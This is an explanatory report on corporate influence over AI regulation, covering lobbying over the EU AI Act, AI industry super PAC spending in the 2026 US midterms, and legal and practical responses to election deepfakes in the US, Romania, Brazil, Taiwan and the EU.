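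Deciding what counts as a mechanism was also difficult. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped instances they couldn't agree on. This made the final labels more careful than the first ones, but another team using the same list might well get a different total.

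Birhane and colleagues cite the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro's looser definition of capture, under which it occurs when agencies consistently adopt policies that regulated firms favor. This definition has some merit because companies rarely write down that they intend to harm the public, and Carpenter and Moss accept that their own stricter standard will miss some real capture. The looser definition seems better for deciding where to investigate, and the stricter one for deciding whether an investigation has found capture.

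*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence that people submit to regulators. US agencies generally must invite public comments before issuing a rule, and they often ask for comments earlier as well. The researchers collected comments on 40 proposed regulations and requests for information about AI. They excluded mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, which reduced 13,698 comments to 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

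Companies' comments cited fewer sources than those of every other group except private individuals. If companies were overwhelming regulators with evidence, we would expect their comments to cite more. The table compares comments of equal length, with businesses set at 1. A dagger marks figures that are not significantly different, statistically, from those for businesses.

| Who commented | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
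|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1† | 3.3 |
| Civil society organizations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2† |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8† |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of information capture through public comments alone. They suggest that firms may leave the legal argument to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as the firms did. Companies weren't unusual in citing themselves. The 38 organizations that produced 55 percent of all self-citations included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. Businesses did stand out for relying on preprints, papers that hadn't gone through peer review, for 64 percent of the citations to their own research.

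But the number of citations is a poor measure of how much a company controls what regulators know. A developer can describe the results of its own unpublished safety tests without citing anything, and outsiders can't check those claims. The researchers also excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put its most technical material. Their results suggest that the comments themselves are unlikely to overload regulators, but provide very little evidence about whether companies withhold information.

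The study also doesn't show whether the comments changed any rules. Earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final US regulations. Another study in their review, of 854 federal rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it.

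The low number of citations from businesses also fits what the experts told Wei and colleagues. A company that has already convinced officials to ask the question it prefers, or can explain its position in a private meeting, has less need to send them a long list of sources. Neither study tests this directly. To test it, researchers would have to follow individual decisions from the first draft to the final rule and compare what changed with what each group had asked for.

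### The fight over the EU AI Act

Corporate influence on the EU's AI Act can be traced because the EU published successive versions of the law and the companies' main demands are known. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal focused on risky uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. In June 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, the European Parliament added binding duties for developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

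Companies tried to limit these duties. Some argued that the EU should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models. A European expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described efforts to widen an exemption for open-source models and raise the amount of computing power above which the law would treat a model as advanced. Lobbyists also appealed to national interests, asking governments for better treatment of local AI companies.

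One of those companies was Mistral, a French startup. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from the requirements. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

In 2023, 77 percent of the meetings about AI that senior members of the Commission registered were with industry. But these lobbying records don't cover companies' meetings with national governments, which came close to blocking the rules. The most important conversations may have taken place in Paris, between former colleagues.

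The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have to meet basic requirements, mostly about transparency, and developers of the most powerful models would also have to assess and reduce serious risks. Open-source models would be exempt from some of the requirements unless they were among the most powerful.

There is good evidence that companies intended to change the law and acted on that intent, but it is less clear that the case meets the rest of the strict definition of capture. The Act's stated purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but also to promote the use of AI. Lighter duties for smaller developers could promote AI use at some cost to those protections, and it isn't obvious that the public loses overall.

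Whether policy moved towards the industry depends on the starting point. The final AI Act gave companies lighter duties for most models than the Parliament's version, but it regulated general-purpose models much more directly than the Commission's original proposal. Companies also got less than France, Germany and Italy had offered them. France had its own reasons to want a successful national AI company, so it might have taken the same position without lobbying. The industry's influence seems to have been partly successful. If this was capture, it was probably weak, because the EU still adopted binding rules for the most powerful models.

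After the Act became law, the argument moved to how the EU would apply it. Companies took part in drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models. Critics cited by Birhane and colleagues say the drafters weakened the code at each stage, until protections for human rights were optional. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause important parts of the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive.

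That October, Birhane and colleagues note, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, went from calling for "simplification" to explicitly advocating deregulation. In November the Commission proposed changes to the Act, including a delay of up to 16 months to the duties for most high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026.

This proposal comes closer to the strict definition than the 2023 compromise did. Elected lawmakers had agreed on the Act's duties and the date, so the Act now provides a benchmark for the public interest. The proposal also moved toward what companies had publicly requested, though it didn't go as far. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to simplify the Act. But the similarity between the request and the proposal can't establish this, for the same reason that Olney's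 letter can't establish what the railroad commission did.

The Commission justified the delay by pointing to the late arrival of the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to use to comply with the high-risk rules. If the work was simply harder than expected, a delay could be sensible regardless of lobbying, because companies would otherwise spend money guessing what the law required. But one of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing down the bodies that write AI standards. If they did so here, the industry would have helped cause the problem used to justify the delay, and the case for capture would be much stronger. Records of who held up the standards would be more useful evidence of capture than another count of meetings with the Commission.

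How narrow the interest was also matters. Many of the companies that signed the July letter mainly use AI, and the high-risk rules affect thousands of businesses across Europe, not just a few developers. These businesses are harder to organize than the ten firms in the example, and the public may have shared some of their complaints, since it is also worse off under rules that don't work. But the people the rules would protect, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty system, mostly don't know they are affected.

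A single delay wouldn't meet the definition of capture, which has to be consistent or repeated. The code of practice, the call for deregulation and the proposed postponement are more suspicious together than any of them is alone. Scheppele judged Orbán's changes to the Hungarian courts in a similar way, by looking at the whole series. But for each step, somebody still has to show what the companies asked for, what officials would have done without them, and who was worse off because of the difference.

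## Did AI industry money decide races in the 2026 US midterms?

AI industry money may have tipped some primaries in 2026, but there is no good evidence that it decided a general election. Most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed in close November races lost. The money could still affect AI policy, because legislators may respond to the threat of spending against them as well as to past spending.

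### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of the money passed through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, runs the largest network. It wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI that would override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Together they have given $125 million, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

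The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and opposes freezing state laws unless adequate federal ones replace them. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums went to opponents of regulation, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

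Each network spends through two super PACs, one for each party. Leading the Future has sent about $20 million to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and another $20 million to American Mission, which supports Republicans. Public First Action has sent $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, for Republicans. A network can therefore help allies in both parties without either party's voters seeing its name.

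Each network also includes a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to Public First Action could not pay for elections. Outsiders can't easily check this, and a restricted gift can free other money for campaigns. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that American Mission and Think Big, in the other network, had hidden whom they were paying. It alleged that each had sent over 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware companies registered on the same day (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026).

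### Why the totals differ

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), which uses FEC filings up to November 3. Other published totals are much larger or smaller, mainly because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds up what donors gave, while Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports what Leading the Future said it had raised.

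| Amount | What it counts | Source | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups | Campaign Legal Center | September 2026 |
| Over $140 million | Fundraising announced by Leading the Future and its affiliates | Axios | April 2026 |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs for or against federal candidates | White | November 3, 2026 |
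| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks in primaries | Sledge | Late October 2026 |

These figures overlap, so adding them together would count some money more than once. If Brockman gives Leading the Future a dollar, and Leading the Future passes it to Think Big to spend on an advertisement, that dollar appears in three sets of records. Think Big had raised $25 million by mid-October, $24.5 million of it from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Think Big*.

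Trackers also group the committees differently. In late June, WYSU (2026) reported a total of $16.6 million for Public First's super PACs, and four days later Fortune (2026) reported nearly $28 million for "pro-safety" groups. Fortune's category is wider, and the New York primary discussed below took place between the two reports. The table's two election-spending totals exclude state races, where the money has gone largely to eight states, including California, Florida and Texas, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

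### New York and South Carolina

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, came a close second. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

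The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and had co-sponsored Bores's law, so Bores's defeat was only a partial win for Leading the Future. Public First lost its candidate but may have gained an ally in Congress. The $8 million could have made the difference in a close race, but so could the $15 million on the other side, or the rest of the more than $40 million that outside groups spent.

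In the South Carolina Senate race, two super PACs in Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, the most the AI industry spent on a competitive general election. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the spending at nearly $4.1 million and notes that some of it paid for Graham's primary runoff. The money may have helped Graham win the nomination and then given Andrews a line of attack.

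The race in North Carolina's 1st District was similar. American Mission helped Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary in March, and Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described her and two primary winners in Texas as all but certain to reach Congress. In the general election, an advertisement attacked Buckhout for having AI super PAC support, and the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against her. She lost by about three points.

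Public First also lost races. In Florida's 25th District, it spent $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, more than three times what Think Big spent on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. It did better in Colorado's 8th District, where it opposed a Republican incumbent who lost his seat. But Public First also backed Republicans who lost, which suggests that party mattered more in November than a candidate's position on AI.

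### Advertisements that left out AI

Most of these groups' advertisements did not mention AI. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and found groups with the same funders making opposite appeals. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA," while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior." Public First's super PACs also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience.

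The groups had a practical reason to avoid the subject, since polls found widespread distrust of AI in both parties. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober in his primary. A primary voter could have watched many of its ads without learning that AI investors had funded them or that those investors cared about the race because of AI policy.

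This makes the results hard to interpret as verdicts on AI, because voters can't endorse or reject a policy that nobody has told them is at stake. Voters learned about the money mainly when an opponent brought it up, which happened often in 2026. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so its claim that the message won votes needs better evidence. But the count suggests that many campaigns expected the message to help.

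### Votes on data centers

Voters in ten states decided directly on 41 local ballot measures about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. They went against the industry on all but one, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and at least five others banned all data centers. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing over $450 million. The apparent exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers.

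The near-unanimous results exaggerate national opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organized. Some of the measures were only advisory. Still, an October poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

These votes are weak evidence of how people want governments to regulate AI models. Residents worried about electricity, water, noise and land, and someone could oppose a data center next door while wanting light rules for the software it runs. The votes do fit Olson's argument about small groups with a lot at stake, because a new data center places large burdens on a few thousand neighbors.

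### Why win rates don't measure influence

By early July, 25 of the 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future whose primaries were over had won, according to a CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Every candidate Public First had supported except Bores had also won. The two networks wanted opposite policies, but both had nearly perfect records because they mostly worked in different races and chose candidates who were likely to win anyway.

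A group can get a high win rate without changing any results by mostly backing favorites. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50 percent chance. If its money has no effect, it can expect to win 43 of the 50 races, or 86 percent. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and a model for the AI groups, claimed a win rate of about 92 percent in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

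The AI groups also avoided difficult races in the autumn. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending on a sure winner has no effect on the election, but it makes sense if the aim is access or goodwill, and it could influence how the winner votes in Congress.

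Low win rates can mislead too. A group may spend heavily on an ally because that ally is in trouble, which makes its money look useless or even harmful. A fairer test would compare candidates who polled similarly before the spending began, preferably in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

### Legislators who are never attacked

Election results are even worse at showing deterrence. Suppose a super PAC spends $8 million attacking one sponsor of an AI bill, and ten other legislators then quietly drop theirs. A tracker of election spending would record the one race and miss the ten dropped bills. A fully effective threat wouldn't appear in the tracker at all, because the group wouldn't have to spend anything.

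Nobody has shown that this happened with AI in 2026, and at least one legislator stood firm. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He refused, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But the pressure came from the White House rather than the industry, and a legislator who gave in would have been much less likely to make the news.

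Researchers could look for deterrence by following bills and their sponsors before and after two events, the launch of Leading the Future in August 2025 and its attack on Bores. Legislators facing a competitive primary had more to fear than those who were retiring. If they became less likely than retiring legislators to introduce AI bills, or more likely to withdraw or weaken them, that would be good evidence of deterrence. The gap should be smaller for bills that AI investors don't care about. If it isn't, legislators facing a primary may simply have been busier.

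Draft bills would also help, since a bill that nobody introduces leaves no voting record. Confidential interviews with legislative staff would help too, especially about whether lobbyists had mentioned campaign money. The same study should look for pressure in the other direction, because a legislator might support strict rules out of fear of Public First.

Any deterrent effect may now be weaker. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy thought the group was unlikely to repeat its negative campaign against Bores, according to an article reposted by Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to fund two more attacks as large as the one on Bores.

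### Resistance or dependence?

The South Carolina result, the data center votes and the defeats of other big spenders could be read as voters resisting concentrated money. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, notes that the candidate Elon Musk backed lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. However, a strong year for Democrats would explain much of this on its own. AI super PACs also spent more to benefit Democrats ($50.2 million) than Republicans ($28.8 million), though the New York primary accounts for a large part of the difference. Many candidates they helped are now in Congress.

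The other interpretation is that both sides of the debate over AI rules now depend on AI companies and their investors. The Campaign Legal Center treats donors linked to OpenAI and Anthropic as a single industry effort to buy influence. That goes too far if it implies that the two networks want the same thing, since they spent over $20 million fighting each other in one district. Anthropic may be right about what the public needs, but a voter who wants stricter rules now relies heavily on a company that would have to follow them and could prefer rules that are harder for its competitors to meet.

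The evidence for dependence seems stronger, at least on AI models. Data center opponents won dozens of local votes without a comparable network, and smaller groups such as the Guardrails Alliance can take part in congressional races. But the $612,000 the Alliance spent in North Carolina is about 4 percent of what Public First spent on Bores. If Anthropic changed its mind about regulation, or decided that politics was bad for business, supporters of stronger safeguards would have trouble replacing its money before the next election.

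## How can elections and public debate be protected?

Fast corrections that people can check for themselves, and narrow rules against lies about how to vote, seem to offer the best balance of protection and risk. Broad bans on deceptive content are easier to abuse, and general warnings about fakes make people doubt true information too. Hardly any tests have measured how these steps affect votes.

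### Deepfake laws in US courts

There is no federal rule on deepfakes in political advertising, but more than 30 US states had passed laws on them by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most of these laws require a label. California requires political committees to disclose when AI generated or substantially altered an advertisement, as WashU Law's *Political Media* explains. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to name the AI tool and the date, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. A few states, including Maryland, Texas and Minnesota, ban some deceptive fakes, and others let the person depicted sue.

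Unlike a label, which informs voters and leaves the message in place, a ban can keep a fake from spreading, but someone has to decide during a campaign which political messages are too deceptive to share. US courts therefore apply strict scrutiny to such bans, which survive only if the state has a compelling reason to restrict the speech and no less restrictive measure would work. Judges have readily accepted that protecting elections is a compelling reason, but several laws have failed the second part of the test.

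California's AB 2839 banned realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's chances or undermine confidence in an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued minutes after the governor signed it, according to his lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). Judge John Mendez struck down the law (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025). He objected that it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, and that it let anyone who received a fake sue the person who posted or even reposted it. He also thought that compulsory labels on parody would "kill the joke" (Bloomberg Government, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'*, 2025).

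Earlier that month Mendez had struck down a second California law, which would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California appealed, and both sides had filed their briefs by March 2026.

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's deepfake law in January 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), even though it exempted fakes with a clearly visible disclaimer. *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) lists the alternatives Park thought Hawaii could have used, which included crowd-sourced fact-checking, factual statements by the state, a public database of deceptive content and a campaign to teach voters how to spot it.

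In September 2026 a federal judge found that Montana's law on deepfakes in campaign advertisements probably discriminated by viewpoint. The law required only disclaimers, and only on negative advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers, and three candidates had complained to the state. The judge's order protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026) reports that the ruling came in time for the committee to use AI in the midterm campaign.

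Minnesota's deepfake ban is still in force, but no appeals court has decided whether it is constitutional. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled that Kohls couldn't challenge the ban because he labeled his videos as parody, so no reasonable person would take them for real. The other plaintiff, a state legislator who had voted for the law, waited sixteen months before asking for an emergency order. Elon Musk's company X has also sued. A judge rejected its early request for a ruling because X hadn't shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). Minnesota has since asked the court to dismiss an amended version of the suit for the same reason (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

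These rulings leave room for narrower laws. Mendez suggested that California could target false statements about when, where and how to vote, or allow only candidates actually harmed by a fake to sue. A rule about voting procedures is harder to abuse because the date of an election is a matter of fact. A neutral labeling rule for paid advertisements, covering flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, would also avoid the problem in Montana.

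Mendez also argued that existing laws, such as those on defamation, already give victims a remedy. The best-known American case shows both the value and limits of older laws. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, a political consultant arranged calls to thousands of voters in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under its rules on telephone calls, but a jury later acquitted him of voter suppression.

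### Labels, corrections and training

Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that less restrictive measures would fail. Mendez found that California lacked substantial evidence of this, although the state's expert had testified that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. Experiments give each side some support.

Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) pooled 21 experiments on fact-checkers' warning labels, with about 14,000 American participants. In a study of nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) labeled both human-written and AI-generated headlines as AI-generated. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) put authorship labels on persuasive policy messages. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) tested Facebook's tips for spotting false news, and Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users short videos about manipulative techniques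 such as emotional language.

| Measure | Effect on its target | Effect on other content |
|---|---|---|
| "False" labels from fact-checkers | Belief down 28%, sharing down 25% | False headlines without a label may seem more credible |
| "AI-generated" labels on headlines | Rated accuracy down about 3 points | Similar fall for true headlines |
| "AI-generated" labels on policy messages | No detectable loss of persuasion | No comparison |
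| Literacy tips, US | Share rating false headlines accurate fell from 32% to 24% | Small fall for mainstream news |
| Videos about manipulation | Recognition of techniques up about 5% | No comparison in the YouTube trial |

Labeling a claim as false works much better than labeling it as AI-generated. Almost everyone in the Gallegos experiment believed the label, yet the messages still moved opinion by nearly 10 points. This makes sense, because an AI can write a good argument and a true headline. For the same reason, labeling every use of AI would make honest users somewhat less credible and do little to stop a persuasive chatbot. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) found that deepfake labels have a related weakness, because people kept relying on what they had seen in a deepfake video even after reading and believing a warning that it was fake.

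Labeling some false headlines can also make the unlabeled ones seem more credible. In an experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020), people were willing to share 30 percent of false headlines when none had labels. When some had labels, people were willing to share only 16 percent of the labeled false headlines, but 36 percent of the unlabeled ones. Fact-checkers always miss some false headlines, so this effect offsets part of the benefit of labeling.

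Literacy training and general warnings risk making people more suspicious of everything. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on about 6,000 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that they reduced belief in true statements as well as false ones. Suppose a course lowers belief in false headlines by 8 points and in true headlines by 2. If 5 of every 100 headlines are false, the course prevents 0.4 false beliefs and causes people to reject 1.9 true headlines. By this count, it does more good than harm only if more than a fifth of headlines are false. Some false beliefs matter far more than a missed headline, which the count ignores, but it is still a reason not to train the whole population to be suspicious.

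The content of the training matters. Altay and colleagues (2024) gave tips for recognizing reliable news to nearly 4,000 Americans, who then got better at telling true from false and trusted traditional media more. The tips in Guess's study had no effect on a sample in rural northern India, so results from well-educated online participants may not carry over to others.

Unlike most fact-checkers, election officials often know which rumors are coming, because claims about rigged machines and dead voters return at every election. John Carey and colleagues (2025) found that explaining to people in the United States and Brazil, in advance, how officials keep elections secure raised confidence in the vote and reduced belief in fraud. The facts seemed to matter more than the warning that false claims were coming. But officials in a rigged election could offer the same reassurance, so it deserves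 trust only where outsiders can inspect the count.

Corrections also work better when they are fast. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X that Kohls's side had recommended to the court. A note cut later reposts by almost half but total reposts by only about 12 percent, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. California's expert was right about the timing, although late corrections still help.

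### Marks that show where media came from

A provenance system records where a recording came from, not whether it is true. Under the leading standard, Content Credentials, a camera or AI program attaches a cryptographically signed record to each file it produces, and editing software adds any later changes to that record. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. Developers can also add a watermark, a pattern hidden in the image or sound that software can detect.

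Both methods work best for people who want others to verify their work. A screenshot removes the attached record, and someone running an open model can leave out the watermark, so a missing mark doesn't show whether something is real or AI-made. Both methods also depend on platforms showing the information. When the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and they had to open the description to see it.

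K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the US and UK a social media feed with provenance records, which describe where media came from and how it was edited. The records lowered people's trust in deceptive media, but also in honest media when the record was incomplete. If these records become common, a politician could dismiss a genuine phone video because it lacks one. Governments could also demand records that identify who filmed a protest, so a safe system has to let people prove that a recording is unaltered without giving their names.

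From August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act requires developers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect it, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving developers until February 2027 to mark the output of systems already on the market. The Act is more lenient toward satire than California was, requiring only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. But anonymous propagandists will ignore a duty to disclose, so the rules will mostly help people recognize AI content from law-abiding users.

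### Romania annuls an election

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely registered in early polls, came first in Romania's presidential election with 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence files about the campaign. On December 6 the court annulled the whole election, two days before the run-off and after Romanians abroad had begun voting.

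The files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and a user who paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. They also reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. They compared the campaign to Russian operations in other countries, but didn't prove that Russia ran it or estimate how many votes it changed.

The judges reasoned that hidden funding and the opaque use of digital technology, including AI, had misled voters and given one candidate preferential treatment. They concluded that voters hadn't chosen freely and the candidates hadn't competed on equal terms. On this reasoning, the court didn't need to show that the manipulation had changed the result. The published evidence was mainly about coordinated accounts and paid influencers, with little about AI.

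In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, issued general advice on annulling elections. It said courts should do so only in exceptional circumstances, should set out the violations and evidence precisely, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. It also noted how hard it is to prove that online campaigning affected a result. The evidence in Romania's case had by then become more confusing, because journalists at the news site Snoop had reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, paid for a TikTok campaign that helped Georgescu. The party denied intending to help him.

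Romania held the election again in May 2025, after officials barred Georgescu from running. George Simion, a nationalist who had supported him, won 41 percent in the first round, more than the 37 percent he and Georgescu together won in November. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won the run-off with about 54 percent. Demand for a candidate like Georgescu did not shrink in the rerun, although it should have if TikTok manipulation had created most of it.

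The annulment kept a candidate with concealed support from reaching the presidency, and voters got a new election, in which turnout was higher. But the court overrode more than nine million votes on evidence the public could only partly check. A government that controlled its intelligence services and its constitutional court could do the same to an opponent who had won fairly. Acting promptly against the undeclared payments in October would have been much less risky than annulling the vote in December.

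### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court acts against false content and deepfakes before the vote. Ten days before the presidential run-off in October 2022, it gave platforms two hours to remove content it had ruled false, or one hour close to election day. Platforms that missed the deadline faced fines of at least 100,000 reais (about $19,000) per hour. The court's president could extend an order to identical copies without a new case. In 2024 the court also banned deepfakes in election campaigns, even if they were flattering or the person depicted had approved them. Candidates who break the rule can lose their registration or their office.

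The 2022 system was fast and came from a body independent of President Jair Bolsonaro, who had spent months attacking the voting machines. The court announced his narrow defeat on election night, and power changed hands. It's hard to say how much the removals contributed to this. Despite them, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the capital's government buildings the following January, many believing the election had been stolen from him.

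The danger is that one court can do so much. Its president in 2022, Alexandre de Moraes, also led the Supreme Court's criminal investigation into online disinformation. The electoral court's judges, who had not yet seen a documentary about the 2018 stabbing of Bolsonaro, voted four to three to stop a media company from releasing it until after the run-off. Cármen Lúcia, who voted with the majority, said censorship must not return to Brazil but defended the order as an exception lasting a few days. The court later barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030 for using a meeting with foreign ambassadors to attack the voting system. That decision followed a public trial with a defense and dissenting votes, which makes it easier to justify than the confidential removal orders Leaver describes.

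### Taiwan's fast rebuttals

Taiwan has relied more on answering false claims than on removing them. Under its 2-2-2 rule, ministries aim to respond to a rumor within 20 minutes, with at most 200 words and two images, so the answer is short enough to share. Civic groups also do much of this work. People who receive a suspicious message on LINE, the country's main messaging app, can forward it to the chatbot Cofacts, which replies with an assessment written by volunteers. Andy Zhao and Mor Naaman (2023) found that Cofacts usually answered faster than professional fact-checkers, with comparable accuracy.

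In January 2024, videos spread that seemed to show poll workers miscounting votes in Taiwan's presidential election. Election officials and fact-checkers quickly explained the clips, and they could point out that Taiwanese poll workers hold up each paper ballot and read it aloud in front of anyone who wants to watch. A rebuttal from officials is much more convincing when thousands of citizens have seen the count for themselves. For other countries, the public count may be more worth copying than the 20-minute rule.

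Taiwan's experience alone cannot show how much the rebuttals helped. Its voters have lived with Chinese influence operations for years, which may make them unusually alert. Fast rebuttals can also be wrong, and a ministry may describe justified criticism as a rumor. But people are still free to repeat a claim the ministry has denied, and independent fact-checkers can side with the critics, so mistakes are easier to correct than under a removal order.

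Taiwan also has harsher laws. Police can refer people to court for spreading rumors that disturb public order, although judges have dismissed many of these cases. In 2020 the broadcasting regulator refused to renew the license of CTi News, a channel friendly to the opposition, partly because it had repeatedly failed to check facts. Public objections have helped restrain the government. In 2022 the regulator drafted a bill that would have let agencies ask courts to restrict online content, but shelved it after an outcry.

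### Platform duties in the European Union

The EU puts more of the responsibility on platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their design poses to elections, and must let auditors and researchers examine their work. A platform might limit coordinated accounts or change its recommendations, without a regulator ruling on individual posts. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In December 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok had handled election risks in Romania.

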